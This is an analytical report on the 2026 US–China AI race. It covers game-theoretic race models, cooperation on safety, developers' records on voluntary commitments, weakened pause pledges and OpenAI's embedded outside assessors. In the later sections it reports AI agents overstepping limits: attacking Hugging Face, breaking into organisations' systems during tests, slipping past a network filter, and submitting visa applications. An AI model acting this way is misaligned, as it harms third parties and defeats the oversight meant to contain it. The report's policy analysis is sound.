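President Trump said in September 2026, "Whoever wins AI, wins", as The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* reported. The best support for his view that the winner would gain lasting power is that advanced AI could speed up AI research itself, so that a lead of a few months would keep growing. The best objection is that the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 but could not stop the Soviet Union from building its own.

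The Manhattan Project, which built the first nuclear weapons, shows how safety can conflict with speed. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) recounts that the physicist Edward Teller feared a nuclear reaction might ignite the atmosphere and privately urged a delay for more calculations. The team judged ignition improbable and went ahead with the first test, although some members were still worried. But some safety work also improves the product. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of training a model on people's ratings of its answers, a safety technique that also makes models perform better.

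The missile race of the 1950s is evidence both for and against the claim that rivals cannot see each other's conduct. The US Air Force estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of long-range missiles as early as 1959, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning them out "like sausages". When the Americans discovered their mistake in 1961, they had 40 and the Soviet Union had four. Satellite photographs helped to correct the estimate, and satellites can find large data centres today. But they cannot show how thoroughly a company tested a model before releasing it, so the claim is stronger for safety work than for computing power.

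Governments have considerable power over their companies, as the June 2026 directive to Anthropic showed. In China, senior AI executives have generally not called for a slowdown, according to Mint's *AI development pace debate grows*. But American executives openly disagreed with their government that September. Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for companies to accept outside scrutiny and slow down together, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported him. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, replied that such companies wanted rules that would hold back newer competitors and feared lawsuits over their products. Amodei had also asked the United States to curb China's AI capabilities, so he disagreed with his government more about how fast to develop AI than about which country should lead.

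### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses game theory to model several teams competing to build the first powerful AI, assuming that safety precautions slow a team down. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins.

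The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a losing team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. Teams don't care who wins when e is 0, and consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e is 1.

Suppose that n teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s × e more than losing, because the winner can expect s and the losers s(1 − e). But the team would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases the cut makes a disaster more likely, at a cost of ε/n. The team has no reason to change its safety when the gain equals the cost:

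s × e / μ = 1 / n, so s = μ / (e × n)

If this comes to more than 1, every team chooses complete safety. The other cases take more algebra, but the paper's formulas give these chances of disaster when μ is 1:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
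| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

These figures show the direction of each factor's effect, but they are not forecasts, since nobody can measure enmity or μ. Halving the enmity makes a disaster less likely in every case, while adding teams usually makes it more likely. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than corner-cutting. With an enmity of 0.5 and μ at 4, for example, the risk falls from 4.7 per cent with two teams to 4.0 per cent with five, because only weak teams take risks and the best of five teams is seldom weak.

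More surprisingly, the teams are safest when none of them knows any team's capability, including its own. If they know every team's capability, the leader's choice of safety level depends on its lead over the second team. At an enmity of 1, a leader that is 0.2 ahead chooses a safety level of only 0.2, because at any higher level its rival would gain by taking more risk and overtaking it. When μ is 2 and two teams have the maximum enmity, the chance of disaster is zero if neither knows any capability, 33 per cent if each knows only its own, and 42 per cent if each knows both.

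The model covers information about how capable a rival is. It leaves out whether the rival is keeping a rule, which is what inspectors checking a safety agreement want to know, so it is not clearly an argument against inspections. In practice, the two kinds of information are hard to separate, since an inspector who counts chips also learns how fast a country could move. Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust, merging teams into joint projects and sharing technology, and they acknowledge that secrecy can get in the way of trust.

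### Adding luck to the race

In *Racing to the Precipice* the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues allow for luck in a race between two states. If k is a state's capability minus its safety, state i beats state j with probability:

exp(m × kᵢ) / [exp(m × kᵢ) + exp(m × kⱼ)]

The number m measures how decisive a small advantage is. A state that is 0.5 ahead wins 62 per cent of the time if m is 1, and 95 per cent if m is 6. As m grows without limit, the result approaches that of the earlier model.

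More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a state can greatly improve its chance of winning by cutting safety a little. When luck matters more, cutting corners adds risk for little gain, so both states are more careful.

The two models differ most on what happens when states learn each other's capabilities. Armstrong and colleagues find that this knowledge is never safer than complete ignorance, and that between bitter rivals it is often more dangerous than each side knowing only its own strength. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that states compete less when they discover a wide gap in capabilities, but cut safety drastically when they discover they are close. The first effect is stronger unless the race is highly decisive, so open knowledge of capabilities is often safer than each state knowing only its own. In their plotted results, the second effect becomes stronger at m = 6,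 where m measures how decisive the race is.

In another version of the model, the loser of the race can also cause a disaster. This fits AI better than a model in which only the winner can, because companies in both countries already release powerful systems. Each state invests less in safety in this version, because safety work slows it down just as much but its rival's carelessness could undo the benefit. If neither state knows its own or its rival's capabilities, both affect the overall risk equally, and enmity is at its maximum, each chooses half as much safety as it would if only the winner could cause a disaster.

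The historical evidence for the second model is suggestive at best. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important work on nuclear fission when nobody knew whether a bomb was practical. By 1942 the Americans and British were more confident that it was, and the United States spent heavily to build one quickly. But the United States had also entered the war in December 1941, which would have made it hurry in any case.

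### When one breach could decide the race

Both models treat the race as a single contest, but parties to an agreement deal with each other repeatedly. The threat of later punishment can deter them from breaking it, unless one of them gains a decisive lead.

Take the earlier payoffs: 3 per period if both states comply, 5 for cheating alone and 1 if both cheat. If the next period counts for 0.9 as much as the present one, permanent compliance is worth 3 / (1 − 0.9), or 30. Now suppose that a breach has a probability w of producing a decisive lead, which pays 5 in every later period. If it fails, the rival retaliates and the cheater gets 1 in every later period. The breach is then worth:

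5 + w × (0.9 × 5 / 0.1) + (1 − w) × (0.9 × 1 / 0.1) = 14 + 36w

This exceeds 30 when w is above about 0.44. Without a decisive lead, cheating would be worth only 14, and the agreement would hold easily.

Patience does much less to sustain compliance here than in the basic game, because a patient state also puts a high value on permanent victory. Raising the weight on the next period from 0.9 to 0.99 raises the limit on w only from 0.44 to 0.49, and more patience cannot raise it above 0.5. The value of a decisive lead matters more, since doubling it from 5 to 10 per period would make compliance fail once w exceeded 0.2.

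Fast detection helps by lowering w, since a rival that discovers a secret project early can respond before it succeeds. But each government acts on its own estimate of w, and the agreement fails if either estimate is too high. Even a state that doubts its own chances might break the agreement first if it thinks its rival is about to.

### If both sides would rather hold back

Rivals do not always gain by cheating. In the stag hunt, a story from the philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau, hunters can catch a deer only if they all stay at their posts, but any of them can leave and catch a hare alone. A share of the deer is worth more than a hare, so a hunter who trusts the others will stay, but one who expects them to leave will go after a hare too.

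An AI race would resemble a stag hunt if leaders believed that racing ahead alone could bring disaster on their own country. Suppose this belief lowers the payoff for cheating alone from 5 to 2, while the other payoffs stay the same. A state that expects its rival to comply with probability p gets 3p on average from complying and 2p + (1 − p) from cheating, so complying is better when p is above 0.5. If the payoff for cheating alone were 2.9, just below the 3 for mutual compliance, p would have to be above about 0.91 for complying to be better.

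In a one-off prisoner's dilemma, reassurance is useless because each side gains by cheating even if it fully trusts the other. In a stag hunt, good evidence that the other side will comply may be enough to persuade a state to comply too. Inspections, shared research on the dangers and regular contact between officials can all provide such evidence.

Repetition makes a prisoner's dilemma more like a stag hunt. In a repeated game with the original payoffs and no possible decisive lead, assume that each state either always cheats or complies until the other cheats. A state does better by complying at first if it sees more than a 6 per cent chance that its rival will too, because it risks only one bad period for the chance of a long, beneficial agreement. If w is above 0.44, however, a state does better by cheating even if it is certain that its rival will comply at first.

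### What leaders said in 2026

Public statements show roughly how each government sees the contest, although leaders also use them to please voters and gain leverage in talks. Trump's remarks in September fit a prisoner's dilemma. He told Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that the United States had to beat China, and called the fear of AI taking over "a hoax", Mint reported. After Xi's visit he said that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes". "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he added, according to CBS News. That attitude would make inspections difficult, since they require some openness from the leading country too.

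Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has taken a more mixed position. In June he called the possibility of China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI, according to an article on Republican Senator Jim Banks' website (*US is ‘superhero’, China ‘supervillain’ in global AI contest, American officials warn*, 2026). That suggests an enmity close to 1, in the terms of *Racing to the Precipice*. Yet in November he said the new dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and that both countries should have "no illusions" about their differences, The Straits Times reported. He seems to want the two countries to cooperate on accidents and compete on everything else.

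The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* reported that Bessent also doubted the two countries would be talking about AI if China were ahead. If he is right, the talks depend on an American lead, but he and Trump disagree about its size. The Miami Herald reported that Bessent put it at three to six months, whereas Trump claimed in September that it was at least a year. By Bessent's estimate the race is close, and in the second model, states that know each other's strength cut safety the most when the race is close.

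On 14 September, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun responded to the executives' call for a slowdown by saying that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt AI governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). The state-backed newspaper *Global Times* accused Amodei of trying to hold back China's AI. The accusation had some basis, since ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026) describes the ministry as responding to a call for American curbs on China's capabilities.

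The next day Guo answered more fully, saying that countries should "promptly strengthen safeguards" to prevent AI from getting out of control, and that no country or company could find effective solutions alone (Xinhua, *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism*, 2026). China's cyberspace regulator had just published a new version of its AI safety framework, which discusses the possibility of AI escaping human control.

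Guo did not say whether China would slow down if the United States did, and Washington has not offered to. It is therefore unclear from the statements whether Beijing would exploit American restraint or match it. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that the most realistic aim for the dialogue was a conversation about how each country sees the risks and what it can do about them at home. That conversation would also help each government judge whether the other sees the race as a stag hunt.

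### Safety work that rivals can share

In the early 1960s the United States shared basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonations, with the Soviet Union. It could do so because the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets. Bucknall and colleagues ask which kinds of AI safety research are similarly safe to share. They consider whether cooperation could advance AI capabilities in general, help a rival catch up, expose secrets, or give a rival an opportunity to do harm.

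| Area | Main danger | Safer choices |
|---|---|---|
| Methods of verification | A rival could hide a flaw that lets it fake compliance, or learn about sensitive hardware | Develop the methods openly and pay outsiders to find flaws |
| Common procedures and standards | A country could steer the standards to favour its own companies | Write down what both sides already know, and define an AI incident |
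| Shared computers and software | A rival could misuse the machines or plant a way in | Share general software for running tests |
| Tests of AI models | Techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities could improve a rival's models | Study how reliable tests are, or test for false and biased answers |

One study, based on expert judgement rather than measurement, concludes that verification and common procedures are easier areas for cooperation than shared infrastructure and model testing. Verification can often confirm a claim that a country has already made, such as how much compute it used, without revealing anything else. Common procedures mostly record existing knowledge. The study does not assess how much good each kind of cooperation would do.

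By this standard, the incident channel is a good place for the United States and China to start, because they still need to define an incident. Bessent's plan to exchange methods for testing advanced models is riskier. The two governments could compare ways of making tests reliable without sharing their most sensitive cyber and weapons tests.

American and Chinese researchers already work together on AI safety. Chinese researchers have been the most frequent foreign co-authors of American AI safety papers since 2017, although most of those papers have no foreign co-author.

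### How rivalry can make AI safer

Fear of a rival gives a government a strong reason to guard its chips and models. After the Shenzhen summit, Bessent told CNBC that the United States would restrict sales of advanced chips to China, Rediff reported. The security that keeps out foreign spies also makes it harder for criminals to steal a model and remove its safeguards. The Treasury has also worked with the 11 largest American banks to repair weaknesses that powerful AI models could exploit, according to The Daily Signal. Those repairs protect the banks against both foreign attackers and runaway AI agents.

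Security against theft can also let a leading team be more careful. In the model in *Racing to the Precipice*, when every team knows the others' capabilities and enmity is maximal, a leader that is 0.4 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.4. If spies stole enough of its work to halve the gap, it would choose only 0.2. A government that wants its companies to test models thoroughly therefore has a reason to prevent theft, even if it cares mainly about winning.

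A well-guarded lead might make the other side more reckless. According to *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a study of risky technology races, a laggard that is only moderately hostile holds back from using a risky technology unless it catches up. But Emery-Xu and colleagues report that, in the same line of research, a wider gap makes the race more dangerous when states are highly hostile.

Rivalry also gives a government good reason to keep a model from being stolen or leaked, but much less reason to delay a model that works well and might behave dangerously. Secrecy can add to the danger if it keeps out independent testers.

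## Whether developers have kept their commitments

AI developers have kept many of their promises to governments but missed some deadlines. They have also weakened the promise that could restrict them most, to stop work on a model if they could not control its dangers.

A company's record raises three separate questions: whether it did what it promised, whether it would have done so anyway, and whether its actions reduced risk. A company can keep a promise that changes nothing, such as a promise to publish facts it already used in its advertising. It can also test a model as thoroughly as it promised and still lose control of it. Outside researchers have mostly studied whether companies did what they promised, because they can answer at least part of that question from public documents.

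### Scores for the 2023 White House promises

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) scored the 16 companies that made voluntary commitments to the Biden White House, 15 in 2023 and Apple in July 2024. It split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has outsiders attack its models. A company earned a point if its own public documents showed by the end of 2024 that it had met the indicator. Two researchers scored each company independently and agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, and the full research team settled the rest.

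The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, ahead of Anthropic (80), Google (77) and Microsoft (73). Amazon and Meta each scored 67 per cent and Nvidia 50. Apple came last with 13 per cent, although it had had less than six months to act. The scores also varied widely between promises:

| Promise | Average score | What lies behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-made sound and images | 92% | Companies that make no such models got full marks; the eight that do averaged 84% |
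| Sharing information about risks | 53% | All 16 had joined a forum for this, but only two showed that they shared information with the government |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
| Protecting model weights | 17% | Eleven companies scored zero |

A zero means only that the researchers found no public evidence. The companies had not promised to publish most of this information, and describing their defences in detail could help thieves, so some companies may have done more than their scores suggest. Other scores were generous because a company got credit for a useful step even if it also did something that undermined it. Meta, for example, earned its point for protecting children by working with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

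The study cannot show how far the promises changed the companies' behaviour. Its automated search covered actions since the start of 2023, but the first companies signed only in July, so it could have counted actions taken before the promises. Every company reported what its models could do, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces. Sharing information with the government looks more like a real change. OpenAI and Anthropic earned credit for this through their 2024 testing agreements with the American government's AI institute, but the institute did not exist when they made the promise, and its creation may have mattered more than the promise did.

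High scores are also weak evidence of safety. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that their red-teaming covered every danger on the White House's list, including models that act on their own. In 2026 both companies disclosed that their models had got into other organisations' systems. Mascellino reports four such cases at Anthropic, all of which began in test environments. The companies' testing did not keep their models contained, though both may still be safer than competitors that test and disclose less.

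### What the Seoul deadline changed

The Seoul commitments are easier to check because each company had to publish a safety framework by February 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had one, so the commitment required little more of them. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in February 2025, and xAI published a draft. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by a non-profit that evaluates AI models, also includes frameworks from Cohere, G42 and the South Korean company Naver. The timing suggests that the agreement led some companies to write a framework they would otherwise have written later or not at all.

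The frameworks did not always contain everything the companies had promised. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, found that most of the 16 original signatories, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had failed to meet at least one part of the commitment. This is a strict test, since a company that left out one element fails along with one that published nothing. But more than a year later, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that Z.ai, the Chinese signatory formerly called Zhipu AI, still had no published framework, and urged Mistral to publish a full one.

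Reports on individual models have also come late or not at all. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its first safety report on the model about three weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments, but the company said it was honouring them. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published its safety information in August. OpenAI published no separate report for GPT-4.1, arguing that it was not a frontier model. The Seoul text calls for companies to be open about how they carry out their commitments but sets no deadline for reporting on a new model, so a company can publish a report after the public has started using the model and still claim to have complied.

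### Grades in 2026

The *AI Safety Index* is the broadest recent assessment. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence available up to 3 June 2026. The index covers companies' safety practices in general, and their record on voluntary commitments is only one part of it.

| Company | 2023 promises, Wang and colleagues | 2026 grade, Future of Life Institute |
|---|---|---|
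| Anthropic | 80% | C+ |
| OpenAI | 83% | C |
| Google | 77% | C |
| Meta | 67% | D+ |
| Z.ai | Did not sign | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | Did not sign | D- |
| xAI | Did not sign | F |
| DeepSeek | Did not sign | F |
| Mistral | Did not sign | F |

The grades depend heavily on the reviewers' judgement, since each decided how to weigh the evidence. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several reviewers share its concerns. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not answer the institute's survey, so they may have lost credit for work they had not published. Mistral objected that the method penalises open models, whose users can add the safety controls they need.

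The institute's findings about written policies are easier to check than its grades. Five companies, including Meta and xAI, published fuller safety frameworks as legal deadlines in the United States and Europe approached. The new laws probably contributed to this, because they can penalise a company that has no framework. But the institute found that the fuller frameworks sometimes lacked measurable thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who makes decisions.

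### The promise to stop

According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if a model approached a danger threshold. Its reviewers thought these changes had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

Anthropic has made the clearest change to its commitments. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, committed the company to pause if its safeguards could not keep up with its models' abilities. A new version took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that under this version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The change may not have broken Anthropic's Seoul commitments, because they let each company set its own thresholds and rewrite its framework.

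A serious argument for the new condition is that if a careful developer pauses alone, less careful ones may reach the most dangerous abilities first, and the pause would not have made the world safer. But the condition requires a pause only from a company with a significant lead. If every developer adopted it, none would have to pause in a close race, which is when they are most tempted to cut corners.

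Other companies' policies also depend on what competitors do. In April 2025 OpenAI said it could adjust its safety requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the danger had changed, to announce the adjustment, and to keep its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's. Google DeepMind says in its framework that whether it adopts some measures may depend on whether others do. Anthropic's earlier policy had already let it lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to create the same danger without such safeguards. These clauses give the least careful developer some influence over other developers' standards.

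Competition with other firms, even American ones, is enough to trigger these conditions. The companies' statements later in 2026 involved China more directly. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. But the Future of Life Institute notes that each would pause or slow down only if well-funded companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped together on terms they could verify. None offered to go first or defined what would start or end a pause. The companies therefore gave rivalry with China as a reason not to stop alone, although competition among American companies would have given them a similar reason.

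Companies have also loosened their limits on military work. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta once banned military uses of their models, but by 2026 all four were seeking defence partnerships. The customers were governments, so the same governments that asked for safety promises were also paying companies to drop some of their limits.

### Work that stopped in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some work in 2026, even though they had weakened their promises to pause. The companies themselves announced the pauses below, and The Wall Street Journal reported the shelved release. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success.

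| Month | What the company did | What came before it |
|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on models meant for release for two weeks, and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August | Its agents attacked Hugging Face in July |
| August | Anthropic halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks | Its models broke into real organisations' systems during tests |
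| September | OpenAI paused all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools | An agent in training got round a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot |
| September | OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests |

None of these decisions resulted from the White House Accord, which the companies signed on 29 September. The pauses followed actual failures, and both companies had reasons to act even without an agreement. Another break-in could have harmed more victims, brought lawsuits and strengthened calls for regulation. The companies may also have wanted to protect people, but their conduct does not show how much each motive mattered.

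OpenAI came closest to what the companies originally promised when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, because it acted on a test result before the public could use the model. But that decision followed months of damaging publicity about its agents. It is harder to know whether a company would hold back a profitable model because of a danger that had not yet caused an incident.

The pauses also show that a developer can stop some work without waiting for China to do the same. Even if every American developer had joined OpenAI's two-week pause, it would have used up only about 8 to 15 per cent of the three-to-six-month lead that Bessent estimated. Pausing for several months without China doing the same would be much harder.

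Outsiders can see that a company has not released a model, but they mostly have to take its word that training has stopped. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined OpenAI's non-profit board in September, argued that the world should judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he also wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level.

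### Assessors inside OpenAI

On 12 September Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting outside evaluators. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised to do the same and spoke of giving them "employee-like access". On 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the first four organisations.

The new evaluators have much more access than evaluators usually had before. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it used the model remotely, including a version without the usual safeguards, and saw the model's unedited reasoning. OpenAI also answered a questionnaire, but METR needed the company's approval to publish its findings. Depending on the assessment, the new evaluators can also examine source code, training data, monitoring systems and copies of models from different stages of training, according to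 ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will study the internal workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish what it finds. Apollo will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice.

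Apollo's terms with OpenAI show how much independence an assessor can have. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo will put six people inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI can remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but cannot remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can tell readers how the missing material affects its conclusions. It can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something, so readers might learn that information was blocked without learning what it was.

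These terms fall short of employee-like access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if someone outside an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. That could discourage the employees an assessor most needs to hear from, such as someone who thinks a manager has hidden a problem.

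OpenAI replied that the industry has no standards for such assessments, that the company expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Three safety employees whom OpenAI had fired said they feared it was retreating from its promise. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been its technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. The published terms support their claim that OpenAI is offering less than Altman promised, though former employees may have grievances.

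Altman made his pledge 17 days before the White House Accord, after the Hugging Face attack and in response to Anthropic's promise, although OpenAI says the programme supports its commitments under the Accord. California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November over what he called 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". OpenAI named the assessors only days later, and the programme would have taken longer than that to arrange, so the lawsuit is unlikely to be the main reason for it. ITPro attributes the programme to political pressure, but thezvi argues that nobody was forcing OpenAI to act. Public alarm and Anthropic's example probably both contributed. Competition between companies seems to have led to a stronger safety promise in this case, although OpenAI has so far kept only part of it.

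### The Accord's first deadlines

As of early December 2026, none of the Accord's deadlines had passed. The deadlines set on 3 December cover four central goals of the Accord, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The first requires the signatories to have internal teams and outside auditors by the end of December.

Some signatories can meet parts of the Accord with arrangements they already have. Crowell & Moring notes that many AI developers employ internal safety teams. OpenAI's board has a safety committee, but its chairman, Zico Kolter, had not commented publicly on the summer's incidents by 11 September, according to *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026). The committee's existence is therefore weak evidence of how well it oversees the company.

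OpenAI can also present its four assessors as outside auditors, but their assessments may not cover everything in the Accord. The first ones focus on alignment and safeguards during training and internal use. An auditor under the Accord would also have to check the controls on biological and chemical dangers.

The Accord does not cover incident reporting, but in October Trump's Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to report incidents, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026), citing a State Department spokesman, reports that the task force's first action was prompted by a model that Anthropic was testing, which had submitted visa applications. Here too, an incident led the government to demand something the companies had not agreed to in advance.

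The Accord's effect will be easiest to see at companies that had the fewest safety arrangements before they signed. In mid-2026 the Future of Life Institute found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team, so if xAI has a working team and a credible auditor by New Year, the Accord will probably have changed its behaviour. The same result at OpenAI may only mean that the company has renamed existing arrangements.
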